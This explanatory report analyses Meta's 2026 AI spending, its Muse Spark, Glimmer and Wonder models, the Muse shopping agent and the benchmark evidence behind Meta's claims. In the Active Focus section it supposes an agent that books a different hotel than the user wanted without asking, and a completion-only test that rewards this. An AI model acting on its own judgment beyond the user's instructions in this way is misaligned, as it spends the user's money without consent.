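This makes Meta's spending riskier, though perhaps by less than it seems. Cloud companies also depend on demand for AI, and some of their largest customers are AI developers that have yet to make a profit. Meta already uses some of its chips very profitably to choose posts and advertisements for 3.64 billion daily users. It could also try to rent out spare capacity, but it would be most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI was weak and prices were low.

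### Can advertising or the Muse agent repay it?

Advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter ($63.06 billion of $64.60 billion). Any return on the AI spending must therefore come from better advertising or from a business that hardly exists yet.

Meta expects to spend $140 billion in 2026. If the equipment and buildings this buys last five years on average, Meta must earn roughly $28 billion a year from them to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff. Buildings last longer than five years, but AI chips may lose most of their value sooner. Each further year of similar spending adds about as much to the amount Meta must earn annually.

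The best-known estimate for the new business comes from Benjamin Black, an analyst at Deutsche Bank. He wrote in October that the Muse agent, launched in September, could supply up to 8% of Meta's revenue by 2030, or about $36 billion. Stock-based pay for Meta's entire workforce was running at about $19 billion a year in mid-2025, so Nusca, who reported the estimate, was too gloomy in thinking that this revenue had no chance of covering the pay of Meta's AI engineers. Computing is the bigger problem. Meta would have to pay for running the agent out of that revenue, and even at Black's upper limit, Muse would do little more than recover the cost of one year's building.

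Black's figures also imply total revenue of $450 billion in 2030. Businesses other than Muse would have to bring in $414 billion of that, about twice Meta's total revenue in 2025. So even under an optimistic forecast for the agent, most of the revenue would come from Meta's existing business, which would have to grow by about 15% a year.

Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta planned to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, and that it could become very profitable within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). The cost of running models has fallen quickly across the industry, so a large improvement is plausible. The target suggests that the agent is expensive to run now.

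Meta's stronger argument is that AI is already paying for itself through advertising, by increasing the time people spend on its apps and making its advertisements more effective. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year before, at an average price 14% higher. Together, these account for the 26% rise in advertising revenue, or $13 billion in the quarter and $52 billion a year at that rate. If AI caused half of that growth, it added about $26 billion a year in revenue, close to the $28 billion above.

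Nobody outside Meta can check how much of the growth in advertising revenue AI caused. Revenue would have grown somewhat without it, because Meta gained users and advertisers' budgets change with the economy. Li (2026), in *Meta earnings series 2/2*, saw a widening gap after the second quarter between the fast-growing advertising business and the cost of the infrastructure.

The advertising results are also weak support for building frontier models in particular. The systems that rank posts and advertisements are mostly different from a general-purpose model such as Muse Wonder, and Meta could improve them without matching OpenAI or Anthropic. Wang quarrelled with Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth over this choice in 2025. The case for Muse Wonder depends more on the risk that, without it, people would come to shop and plan through a rival's assistant. They might then spend less time on Instagram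 and Facebook, and Meta would lose advertising revenue that no ranking system could win back. That fear is reasonable, but nobody can yet estimate how much revenue is at risk.

### How investors reacted

Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" in the statement on third-quarter results that Meta (2026) published on 21 October. Investors seemed to agree at first. Revenue and the forecast for the next quarter both beat analysts' expectations, and Meta's shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading. Investors' mood had changed by the next day, when BNN Bloomberg ran a story headlined "Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites".

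Legal costs may have added to the concern. Hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about 30% of its cash and securities, over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. Otto had written before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would earn them a return. Even so, five days after the results, investors bought $2.5 billion more of Meta's ordinary shares than it had first offered.

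## April to September 2026: the Muse Spark models

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was the first model from the researchers Zuckerberg had hired the previous summer. Over the next five months, Meta updated it three times, published the weights of a smaller related model, and built a consumer agent on Muse Spark.

Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* that a team under Wang had spent nine months on the model, code-named Avocado. Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech but answers only in text. Meta called the model "small and fast by design" in its newsroom post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), but has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture or training data. Muse Spark could take in 262,000 tokens at once, compared with the 10 million Meta had advertised for Llama 4 Scout.

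Users could choose between Instant mode, which answers straight away, and Thinking mode, which reasons step by step first. Contemplating mode, which runs several agents in parallel, was released more gradually. The Meta AI app could also split an everyday task among several agents. In Meta's example of a family planning a trip to Florida, one agent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for children's activities. A shopping mode used Meta's data on people's interests and behaviour.

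Muse Spark was free in the Meta AI app and on its website, but only selected partners had access to its API, which lets other software call the model. In May, Meta began adding the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses.

### What Meta claimed about its training

Meta's technical post, also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), claimed that the company could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with its new methods and fitted a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a curve that relates training computation to performance. In its simplest form it is

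L = A × C^(−α),

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computation, and A and α are constants estimated from the small models. Better methods lower A. If α stays the same, the saving in computation at equal error is

C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α).

Meta did not give its constants. If α is 0.05, about the value that early research on language models found, a tenfold saving in computation corresponds to an error only 11% lower when the same amount is used.

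The claim is plausible, but Maverick was easy to beat because it was a year old and had disappointed people when it was new. Meta also said Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". That presumably excludes the best base models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which keep them private. So the result shows how far Meta had improved on its own earlier work, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Meta trained models as efficiently as its main rivals.

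Curves fitted to small models can also be wrong for larger ones, and Meta's earlier method for planning large models from small runs had not prevented Behemoth's failure. This time Meta planned to test its methods on each model before training a bigger one, an approach it called a scaling ladder. Muse Spark was one of the first models in this series, and Meta could confirm its predictions only by training the larger models already in development.

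Meta reported equally steady gains from reinforcement learning. It tracked two measures: pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem each time, and its attempts are independent,

pass@16 = 1 − (1 − p)^16.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it gives the same answer every time, the extra attempts don't help. Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied because it strengthens whatever already worked. Meta found that the success rates for one attempt and for 16 both rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy also rose on tasks the model had not trained on. Each doubling of the training steps therefore adds about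 the same number of points, so progress is predictable but slows as training continues. Meta reported steps rather than computation, so outsiders can't work out how much computation the gains required.

The training also penalised long reasoning. In effect, the model earned

reward = correctness − λ × (tokens spent thinking),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. On mathematics competition problems, the model first improved by thinking for longer. Then it learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called thought compression, and after that it lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

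Outside measurements support the claim that Muse Spark used tokens efficiently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the model used 58 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used 57 million and scored higher.

Contemplating mode shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If eight agents run in parallel for a minute each, the user waits little more than a minute, but Meta uses eight minutes of computation. Meta reported a score of 38% in this mode on FrontierScience Research, a set of hard scientific problems. It compared the mode with Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro, which is the right comparison because they are its rivals' most intensive settings.

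### How the first model scored

The table combines launch results from *Life After Llama*, Kahn and Artificial Analysis.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Leading rivals in the comparison | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health questions | 42.8% | GPT-5.4, 40.1% | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA | Research on the web by an agent | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6, 73.7% | Meta |
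| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts and figures | 86.4% | GPT-5.4, 82.8% | Meta |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3% | Meta |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that involve images | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Index | Several coding tests combined | 47 | GPT-5.4, 57; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic office work | 1427 | GPT-5.4, 1676; Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1648 | Artificial Analysis |
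| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57; Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | Artificial Analysis |

All three of Muse Spark's leads in the table come from Meta's own figures. The lead on health questions is believable, since more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare the training data for that subject. The 1.1-point lead on DeepSearchQA may be chance, because even with 1,000 questions, a score near 75% would have a margin of error of almost three points.

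Meta was more candid about Muse Spark than it had been about Llama 4. An executive told Axios that the model was not a new state of the art but was competitive at some tasks, such as understanding images and answering health questions. The company acknowledged it was behind in coding and long agentic tasks, and Artificial Analysis found the same weaknesses.

Artificial Analysis said Meta was "back in the AI race". Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on the same scale, so the improvement was very large. The firm also said the model essentially closed the gap to the frontier in one release, which was an overstatement because the two leaders were still five points ahead. Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access, so an outside firm could publish results at launch. But few other testers could check those results until July, because the model had no public API.

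### Three updates in five months

Meta released version 1.1 on 9 July, having trained it to work as an agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the model can lead a project by dividing the work among subagents that run in parallel. When it works as a subagent, it refers decisions beyond its role to the main agent. When operating a computer, it writes a script where that is faster, clicks where that is simpler, and can issue several actions at once. Meta also increased the context window to a million tokens and trained the model to condense its notes during long jobs.

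The release made Muse Spark available to outside developers through a waiting list, at first only in the United States. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Output from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 cost $25, $30 and $50 per million tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Zuckerberg called other developers' pricing "very extreme".

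The cost of a whole task is a better guide than the price per token, because some models use more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) estimated a cost of about $0.26 per task on its index, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4, which had the same score. Customers were therefore getting a real discount. This doesn't show that the model was cheap for Meta to run, because Meta can use its advertising revenue to sell access at low margins or even at a loss.

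Artificial Analysis also found that the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it gives a false answer when it can't give the right one, had fallen from 73% to 38% on a test of factual knowledge. The improvement came from declining to answer more often rather than from greater factual knowledge. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 95% to 82%, and its accuracy slipped from 45% to 41%. Declining to answer is often the better choice for an agent that spends money or sends messages.

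Version 1.1 came first on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools over many steps, with 88.1% against 83.3% for Claude Fable 5. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, runs that leaderboard. Version 1.1 also placed sixth on Text Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes and had embarrassed Meta a year earlier. It was 15 points behind Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 would win about 52% of contests between the two.

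Meta's launch comparisons were selective. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) noted that Meta did not say how Muse Spark 1.1 compared with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta released an image generator the same week and angered many Instagram users by letting people alter photos from others' public accounts without asking the account holders.

Version 1.2 followed on 5 August. It did much better at office work, moving up to fifth on GDPval-AA, but it used about 50% more input tokens than 1.1, so the cost per task rose although the price per token did not. Meta also offered a "contributor" version to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. Willison reported that this version cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a discount of more than 90%. Wang later said that a "meaningful double digit"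 percentage of coders had chosen it. Meta was in effect buying records of real programming work, and it had also moved thousands of its own engineers into producing training data.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave it 62 points at max effort, level with the older Claude Fable 5 and behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Max was limited to a preview for some of Meta's partners. Other developers could use the next setting down, xhigh, which scored 61. Meta told Axios that max would follow after more safety testing (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*).

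Artificial Analysis changed its index between these releases, so the launch scores below are not all on the same scale. The fourth column gives the scores it restated in September.

| Version and effort | Release | Score at launch | On the September index | Best score by any model at the time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | not given | 57 | not given |
| 1.1, xhigh | 9 July | 51 | 53 | 60 | $0.26 |
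| 1.2, xhigh | 5 August | 54 | 57 | 61 | $0.40 |
| 1.3, xhigh | 2 September | 61 | 61 | 66 | $0.55 |
| 1.3, max (limited preview) | 2 September | 62 | 62 | 66 | no price yet |

The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The first Muse Spark's score fell from 52 to 43 when the firm changed the index in the summer, so version 1.1's score of 51 on the new index was an eight-point gain.

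Meta was catching up by September. On the September version of the index, Muse Spark 1.1 had been nine points behind Claude Fable 5, while Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Meta had gained eight points in eight weeks, and the leading score had risen by four. But the gap had also been five points in April, on an older version of the index, so part of Meta's progress over the summer made up ground it had lost when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models.

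Artificial Analysis headed its September post "Meta reaches the frontier". That was reasonable if being at the frontier means being close to the leader. Meta's model was also the cheapest at its level. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 also scored 61 but cost about 70% more per task. These scores were soon out of date. By the time Muse Wonder had replaced Muse Spark 1.3, the older model scored 37 at max effort on a harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* model page.

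Coding had improved most since April. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* product page shows the model at max effort ahead of Claude Opus 5 on all three coding tests. On DeepSWE, which tests long programming tasks, it scored 75.4 to Opus 5's 74.0. Version 1.2 had scored 55.0 a month earlier. Opus 5 stayed ahead on most of the agent tests, and Meta's comparison left out Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out the same week.

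A few of Meta's figures can be checked against the independent ones. The two scores for office work are identical, at 1754. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Meta reported 88.8% and Artificial Analysis measured 86%. A difference in harness could easily explain the gap.

The evidence on long documents is more mixed. Meta's score on a test of finding the right passage in a conversation of 512,000 to a million tokens rose from 55.5 to 98.1 between versions 1.2 and 1.3. But the score on Artificial Analysis' test of reasoning about long documents fell from 83% to 79%. Llama 4 had also done much better at finding passages than at following a story.

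### Closed weights and Muse Glimmer

Muse Spark was the first Meta model that Artificial Analysis had seen released without open weights. Kahn pointed out that it was even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because any developer could buy access to those. Developers who had built products on Llama were worried. They could keep running their existing models, but Meta offered no newer one to adapt. Switching to Muse Spark would mean sending their data to Meta and depending on its prices.

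Meta wrote in its launch post that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model", but gave no date, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The commercial reason for closing the weights is fairly plain, since Meta now wanted to sell access to its best model, and anyone who could download that model could sell access too.

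After version 1.1 came out, the software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that the decision was understandable but that he hoped it was temporary. He also asked Meta to be more open about how it ran its benchmarks, which he thought would remove most of the scepticism about them. Meta's launch posts did link to evaluation documents, so he presumably thought these explained too little.

On 10 August Meta partly kept its promise by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, according to the company's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets any company use, change and sell the model.

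Glimmer is meant to run on a person's own computer. At full precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights need about 60 gigabytes, which fits on one large data centre chip. Compressed to four bits per parameter, they need about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful home computer.

Glimmer's design differs from Llama 4's in ways relevant to Behemoth's problems. It is a dense model, so it has no router between experts. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Glimmer saves memory on long texts with sliding-window attention. In three of every four of its 52 layers, a token can draw only on the most recent 2,048 tokens. This window moves with the token, which avoids the gaps in context that Behemoth's fixed blocks created. Every fourth layer covers the whole text, and SemiAnalysis thought Behemoth had too few such layers. Many other developers use similar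 designs, so Behemoth's problems may not be why Meta chose this one.

Hugging Face used published scores to compare Glimmer with two open models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Excluding safety tests, Glimmer came first on 12 of 22. It was strongest at using software tools, scoring 75.5 on MCP Atlas against Qwen's 62.5. Qwen led at operating a computer through its screen, 75.6 to 65.9, and at command-line work, 60.7 to 51.7. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, the machine learning researcher Raschka considered Glimmer's context window of 131,000 tokens somewhat short for agents, since the other two models natively handle twice that.

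Meta was competitive again among small open models. This served people who want a private assistant on their own computer, but it didn't answer the main objection to the new policy, which was about Meta's best models. In 2024, Meta's strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had been free to download. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow, which would better answer the objection. In October, though, Wang was still citing Glimmer as evidence of Meta's commitment to open source.

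Zuckerberg argued in a long essay and interviews around the release that the United States should remove obstacles that make it harder for American open models to compete. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) presented this as part of a contest with Chinese developers. Meta's own decision to close Muse Spark had left American developers with one fewer strong open model.

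### The Muse agent

On 8 September Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States. It ran on Muse Spark and was available in its own app, on the web and in WhatsApp. Basic use was free, heavier users could subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, and there was no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

The Muse agent can browse the web, fill in forms, send email, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and controls its internet connection. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can use passwords and payment details without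 seeing them, and that it checks with the user before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

People who are asked for approval too often start to agree without reading, so Meta lets the agent carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta can use conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. It said it would not share them with its advertising systems, and promised an encrypted version later in the year whose conversations Meta could not read.

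Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent by 21 October, and that a quarter of them used it every day. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was more than $200. The payment company Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than expected.

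The research firm Sensor Tower had published a similar estimate of total users earlier that week, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. The total includes people who tried the agent once and stopped, so regular use matters more. At the start of October, just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. If a quarter of the 10 million used it daily three weeks later, that would be 2.5 million people. The two figures are consistent if use was growing or if most regular users came back every day.

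That is a strong start for a new product in two countries, but it is weak evidence of the model's quality, because Meta could promote a free agent to billions of people who already used its apps. The agent also launched on Muse Spark, five weeks before Muse Wonder came out.

Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per person than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale, but it has not published a rate. At 5%, a user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse to bring in $300, or 30 purchases at the reported average of $200. Some early users may already shop that much, but people who adopt a new agent in its first six weeks are probably more enthusiastic than later users. Retailers would also have to cooperate, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected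 their adoption to be "uneven", since many don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

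## October 2026: Muse Wonder and the evidence Meta published

Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, five weeks after the Muse agent. Fried reported that their code name had been Watermelon.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Wang claimed first place overall for the models. Wang called them "competitive" with the best, the word he had used in September to compare Muse Spark 1.3 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). Meta's posts went further. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks", and the technical launch post was subtitled "A frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents". If the models do lead, they should come first on tests of that kind of work, and Meta published enough results to check.

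### Who could use which model

Wonder and Full are separate models, and Meta sells them differently. The table draws on *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), in which the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR checked the announcement against Meta's 13-page model card and developer documentation.

| | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's API, paid by the token | Yes | No |
| OpenRouter, a reseller | Yes, at the same price | No |
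| Muse Code, Meta's coding agent | Pay-as-you-go and all subscriptions | Only the $50 and $200 monthly plans |
| Price per million tokens | $4 input, $20 output | No price by the token |

Both accept up to about a million tokens of text, images, video, audio and PDF files, and answer in text. Both have a reasoning effort setting that runs from "minimal" to "max". Meta warns in its documentation that choosing "max" on Wonder does not switch the user to Full.

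Most of Meta's first places belong to Full at max effort. A company that builds a product on the API gets Wonder, which scores lower on most of the tests. As with Llama 4, the headline scores came from a model that most developers could not build on. But this time Meta labelled the two models clearly, and anyone willing to pay $50 a month could use the better one.

Wonder costs 3.2 times as much as Muse Spark 1.3 for input and 4.7 times as much for output. Meta recommends it for programming across many files and for agents that run for hours, and still recommends Spark for large volumes of simpler work. Wonder's output price is 80% of what Claude Opus 4.8 cost in July, when Meta was undercutting its rivals by a much wider margin.

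Running an agent costs less than the list price suggests. At each step, an agent usually resends the model the same long history with a little added at the end. Meta charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and kept in a cache, a 95% discount. In tests of legal work by the evaluation firm Vals AI, Wonder used an average of 11.89 million tokens per task at a cost of $7.08, or about $0.60 per million, so most of the tokens must have been cached input.

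Meta does not train its models on what customers send to Wonder through the pay-as-you-go API. Muse Code subscriptions, however, start in "contributor" mode, which gives customers more use of the models in return for letting Meta train on their code and conversations. Subscribers can switch this off, but programmers who don't check the setting could give Meta their company's source code.

The launch did not immediately change the Muse agent for most users. Meta said it would bring Wonder to Muse soon, starting with paying subscribers, and would later use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone. Meta's developer documentation still listed Wonder as a preview.

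### Active Memory and Active Focus

Meta built the launch around two behaviours that it considers essential for a personal agent. It defines one of them, Active Memory, as carrying important context about a user across conversations and retrieving the details that matter for the task at hand. Suppose someone mentions a nut allergy in June and asks the agent in October to order food for a party. An agent with ordinary memory could name the allergy if asked, but an agent with Active Memory looks for it even though the request doesn't mention it. Wang told Fried the aim was that "nobody is re-explaining themselves every time".

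Active Focus is persistence towards a difficult goal. The agent tries another approach when one fails, works around obstacles and adjusts to new information. It is also supposed to ask for clarification when needed and check with the user before important actions. These aims can conflict. If a website rejects a booking, a persistent agent might try a different hotel, but the user may have wanted only the first one. A test that scores only whether the agent finished the job would reward it for booking the second hotel without asking.

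Meta disclosed little about how it produced either behaviour. It said it trained both models on "diverse, long-running tasks" to help them keep making progress, and scaled up pretraining and reinforcement learning. It did not say in the launch post what the tasks were, how the training rewarded a model for remembering something, or how it discouraged a model from continuing when it should have asked.

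Memory also requires storage outside the model, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Anything it learns about a user in June has to be saved and put back into its context to be used in October. The simplest method would be to send the whole history with every request. At Wonder's list price, filling the context window once costs about $4.19, or $0.21 if all of it is cached, and months of email and conversations might not fit. The alternative is to keep the history in a searchable store and train the model to decide when to search it and what to search for. Meta's phrase "actively retrieving" suggests this method, but the launch post doesn't describe the store or the search.

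That leaves it unclear how much of Active Memory a developer gets by paying for the API. If the behaviour depends on software in Meta's agent, the developer would have to build an equivalent. If Meta trained it into the model, it should work with many kinds of memory store. Fried also pointed out that agents that remember personal information and act on it create new privacy and security risks.

### The results Meta chose to publish

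Meta's table compares Wonder and Full with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nine of its 14 rows cover personal and professional agents, four cover coding, and one is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By PyTorchKR's count, a Meta model came first in seven rows and Opus 5.5 in six. Either Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra came first in the remaining row. On the Artificial Analysis index, Full scored 56 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

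The separate models have different records. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, compared them with Opus 5.5 alone:

| | Rows ahead of Opus 5.5 | Rows behind Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 5 | 9 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 8 | 6 |

Wonder beat all three rivals in only four rows. By Meta's own figures, the model it sells through the API is somewhat behind Opus 5.5 overall, and Full is roughly level with Opus 5.5. Half the rows is a good result for a company that had no competitive model a year earlier, and it supports Wang's word "competitive" more strongly than the claim that the models lead.

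Meta also chose the 14 tests, and a different selection could easily have reversed its record of eight wins and six losses. The table left out Google's models. Still, Meta published its losses, including one on the best-known composite index, which makes the table more informative than a list of wins.

According to the model card, Meta trained the models on text in many languages but did not evaluate all of them, and performance may be worse outside the strongly supported languages. This limit matters because Meta has billions of users worldwide. PyTorchKR found no figure for Korean anywhere in the launch materials.

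### Meta's own test of memory

On MemoryBench, an internal Meta benchmark, Wonder scored 85.6 and Full scored 85.5, ahead of Opus 5.5 (81.5), GPT-6 Astra (81.4) and Fable 5.1 (79.0).

The Stochastic Parrot noted that the model card's paragraph on MemoryBench does not give the number of questions, and without it nobody can say how likely the lead is to be luck. If the score is the share of questions answered correctly, and the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference between scores p₁ and p₂ is

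1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / N],

where N is the number of questions. Setting p₁ to 0.856 and p₂ to 0.815 and solving for a margin of 4.1 points gives N ≈ 630. With 2,000 questions, Wonder's lead over Opus 5.5 would be well outside the margin of error, and with 200 it would be well inside it. Errors are rarely independent when all the models answer the same questions, so a somewhat smaller test might be enough.

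The larger problem is that Meta designed the test around the behaviour it was training for. This helps Meta's model even if Meta didn't train it on the questions. A team that defines good memory, trains a model to fit that definition and then tests for it will tend to beat competitors that define good memory slightly differently. For example, Anthropic might prefer an agent that brings up personal details less often, and that agent could score lower as a result.

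Wonder and Full have almost identical scores on MemoryBench, although Full is the more capable model. This suggests that the benchmark measures general ability less than it measures something the two models share, such as their memory training or the software around them. If so, a rival might close the gap without a stronger model.

Outsiders had not checked the result by the day after the launch. The Stochastic Parrot tried to test Wonder, but its routing service refused the request because the site permits only providers that keep no data. The publication also gave a 24-question recall test to Opus 5.5, Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four answered every question correctly, so the test could not rank them. Simple recall no longer separates the leading models. A useful memory test has to measure how well a model judges what is relevant, and the right answers to such a test are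 easier to dispute.

FocusBench, which Meta uses to measure Active Focus, raises similar questions. Meta names the test in its launch post but doesn't describe its tasks or scoring. Meta's definition of Active Focus covers both persistence and restraint, so it would be useful to know whether an agent loses points for finishing a task by ignoring an instruction, or for failing to ask before an important step.

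Meta's results also include a Personal Superintelligence Index, which combines seven parts. Meta named the index after its own goal for the Muse models, so it is best read as a measure of how well a model suits that goal. If the parts have equal weight, a model that led by 14 points on one part and tied on the other six would be two points ahead overall. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

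### Long programming projects

SWE-Marathon is better evidence because another organisation, Abundant AI, built it, although Meta ran its own models on it for the launch table. The benchmark is designed to test whether coding agents can keep a large project coherent while processing up to a billion tokens. ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026) describes 20 tasks of four kinds: copying a software library, copying a complete web product, machine learning engineering, and algorithmic problems. An agent might have to write a compiler or rewrite an entire codebase. Scoring uses hidden tests and compares the result with the original software's behaviour. Another agent also operates the finished product, and further checks guard against cheating.

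Meta's table lists 57.5% for its best model and 46.3% for Opus 5.5. This is one of Meta's largest leads, and it is on the kind of sustained work that Active Focus is meant to improve. But Meta notes in its model card that the comparison did not use a common harness. On a job this long, the harness may control when the agent's notes are condensed, how it recovers from a crash and how many subagents can work at once. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore be due to the harness rather than the model.

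Full's lead is much smaller on the benchmark's official leaderboard, at 1.8 points compared with 11.2 in Meta's table. PyTorchKR found Full at 53.1% on the leaderboard, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 51.3%. Meta's table does not include Sonnet 5.5, which is a separate model from Opus 5.5. Most of the difference between the two leads comes from leaving out Sonnet 5.5, and the rest from Full's lower score on the leaderboard.

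Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points. Meta's lead over Opus 5.5 equals a little more than two tasks, and Full's lead over Sonnet 5.5 equals about a third of one. None of the scores is a multiple of five, so they must be averages of several attempts or include partial credit. Either would reduce the effect of luck on any one task, but 20 projects are still a small sample of all the software people might want. If each task were attempted once and marked pass or fail, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Full and Sonnet 5.5 are best regarded as tied.

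Meta also reported 79.0 on DeepSWE, another test of long programming tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 75.4 at max effort six weeks earlier, so the improvement was modest if Meta ran the test the same way both times. Together, the two results are good evidence that Meta is among the leaders in long coding work, but they do not establish a clear lead.

### Legal work

For professional tasks, Meta used the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. The model receives source documents with detailed instructions and must produce a piece of legal work, such as a contract with tracked changes. Harvey publishes some of the tasks and keeps others private.

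Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 of the private tasks as of 30 October. Vals AI ran every model in its own improved version of Harvey's harness, with the same tools for reading, editing and searching files and no internet access. Vals AI also found a way to test Full, which Meta does not offer through its API.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
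| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 | 29 minutes |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.0% | $13.63 | 3 hours 59 minutes |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | $7.08 | 15 minutes |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | $5.41 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.4% | $16.61 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | $21.38 | 58 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | $25.46 | 33 minutes |

The scores look low because a task counts as passed only if the work meets every one of its criteria. Wonder met 96.0% of individual criteria but passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. If a task has n criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability q, its chance of passing is

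P(pass) = qⁿ.

With q = 0.96, a pass rate of 23.8% corresponds to about 35 criteria per task. On the same assumptions, Opus 5.5's rate of 9.2% implies a q of about 0.934. A difference of less than three percentage points on each criterion can therefore more than double the pass rate. Real errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so this is only a rough explanation of why the gap in pass rates looks so large.

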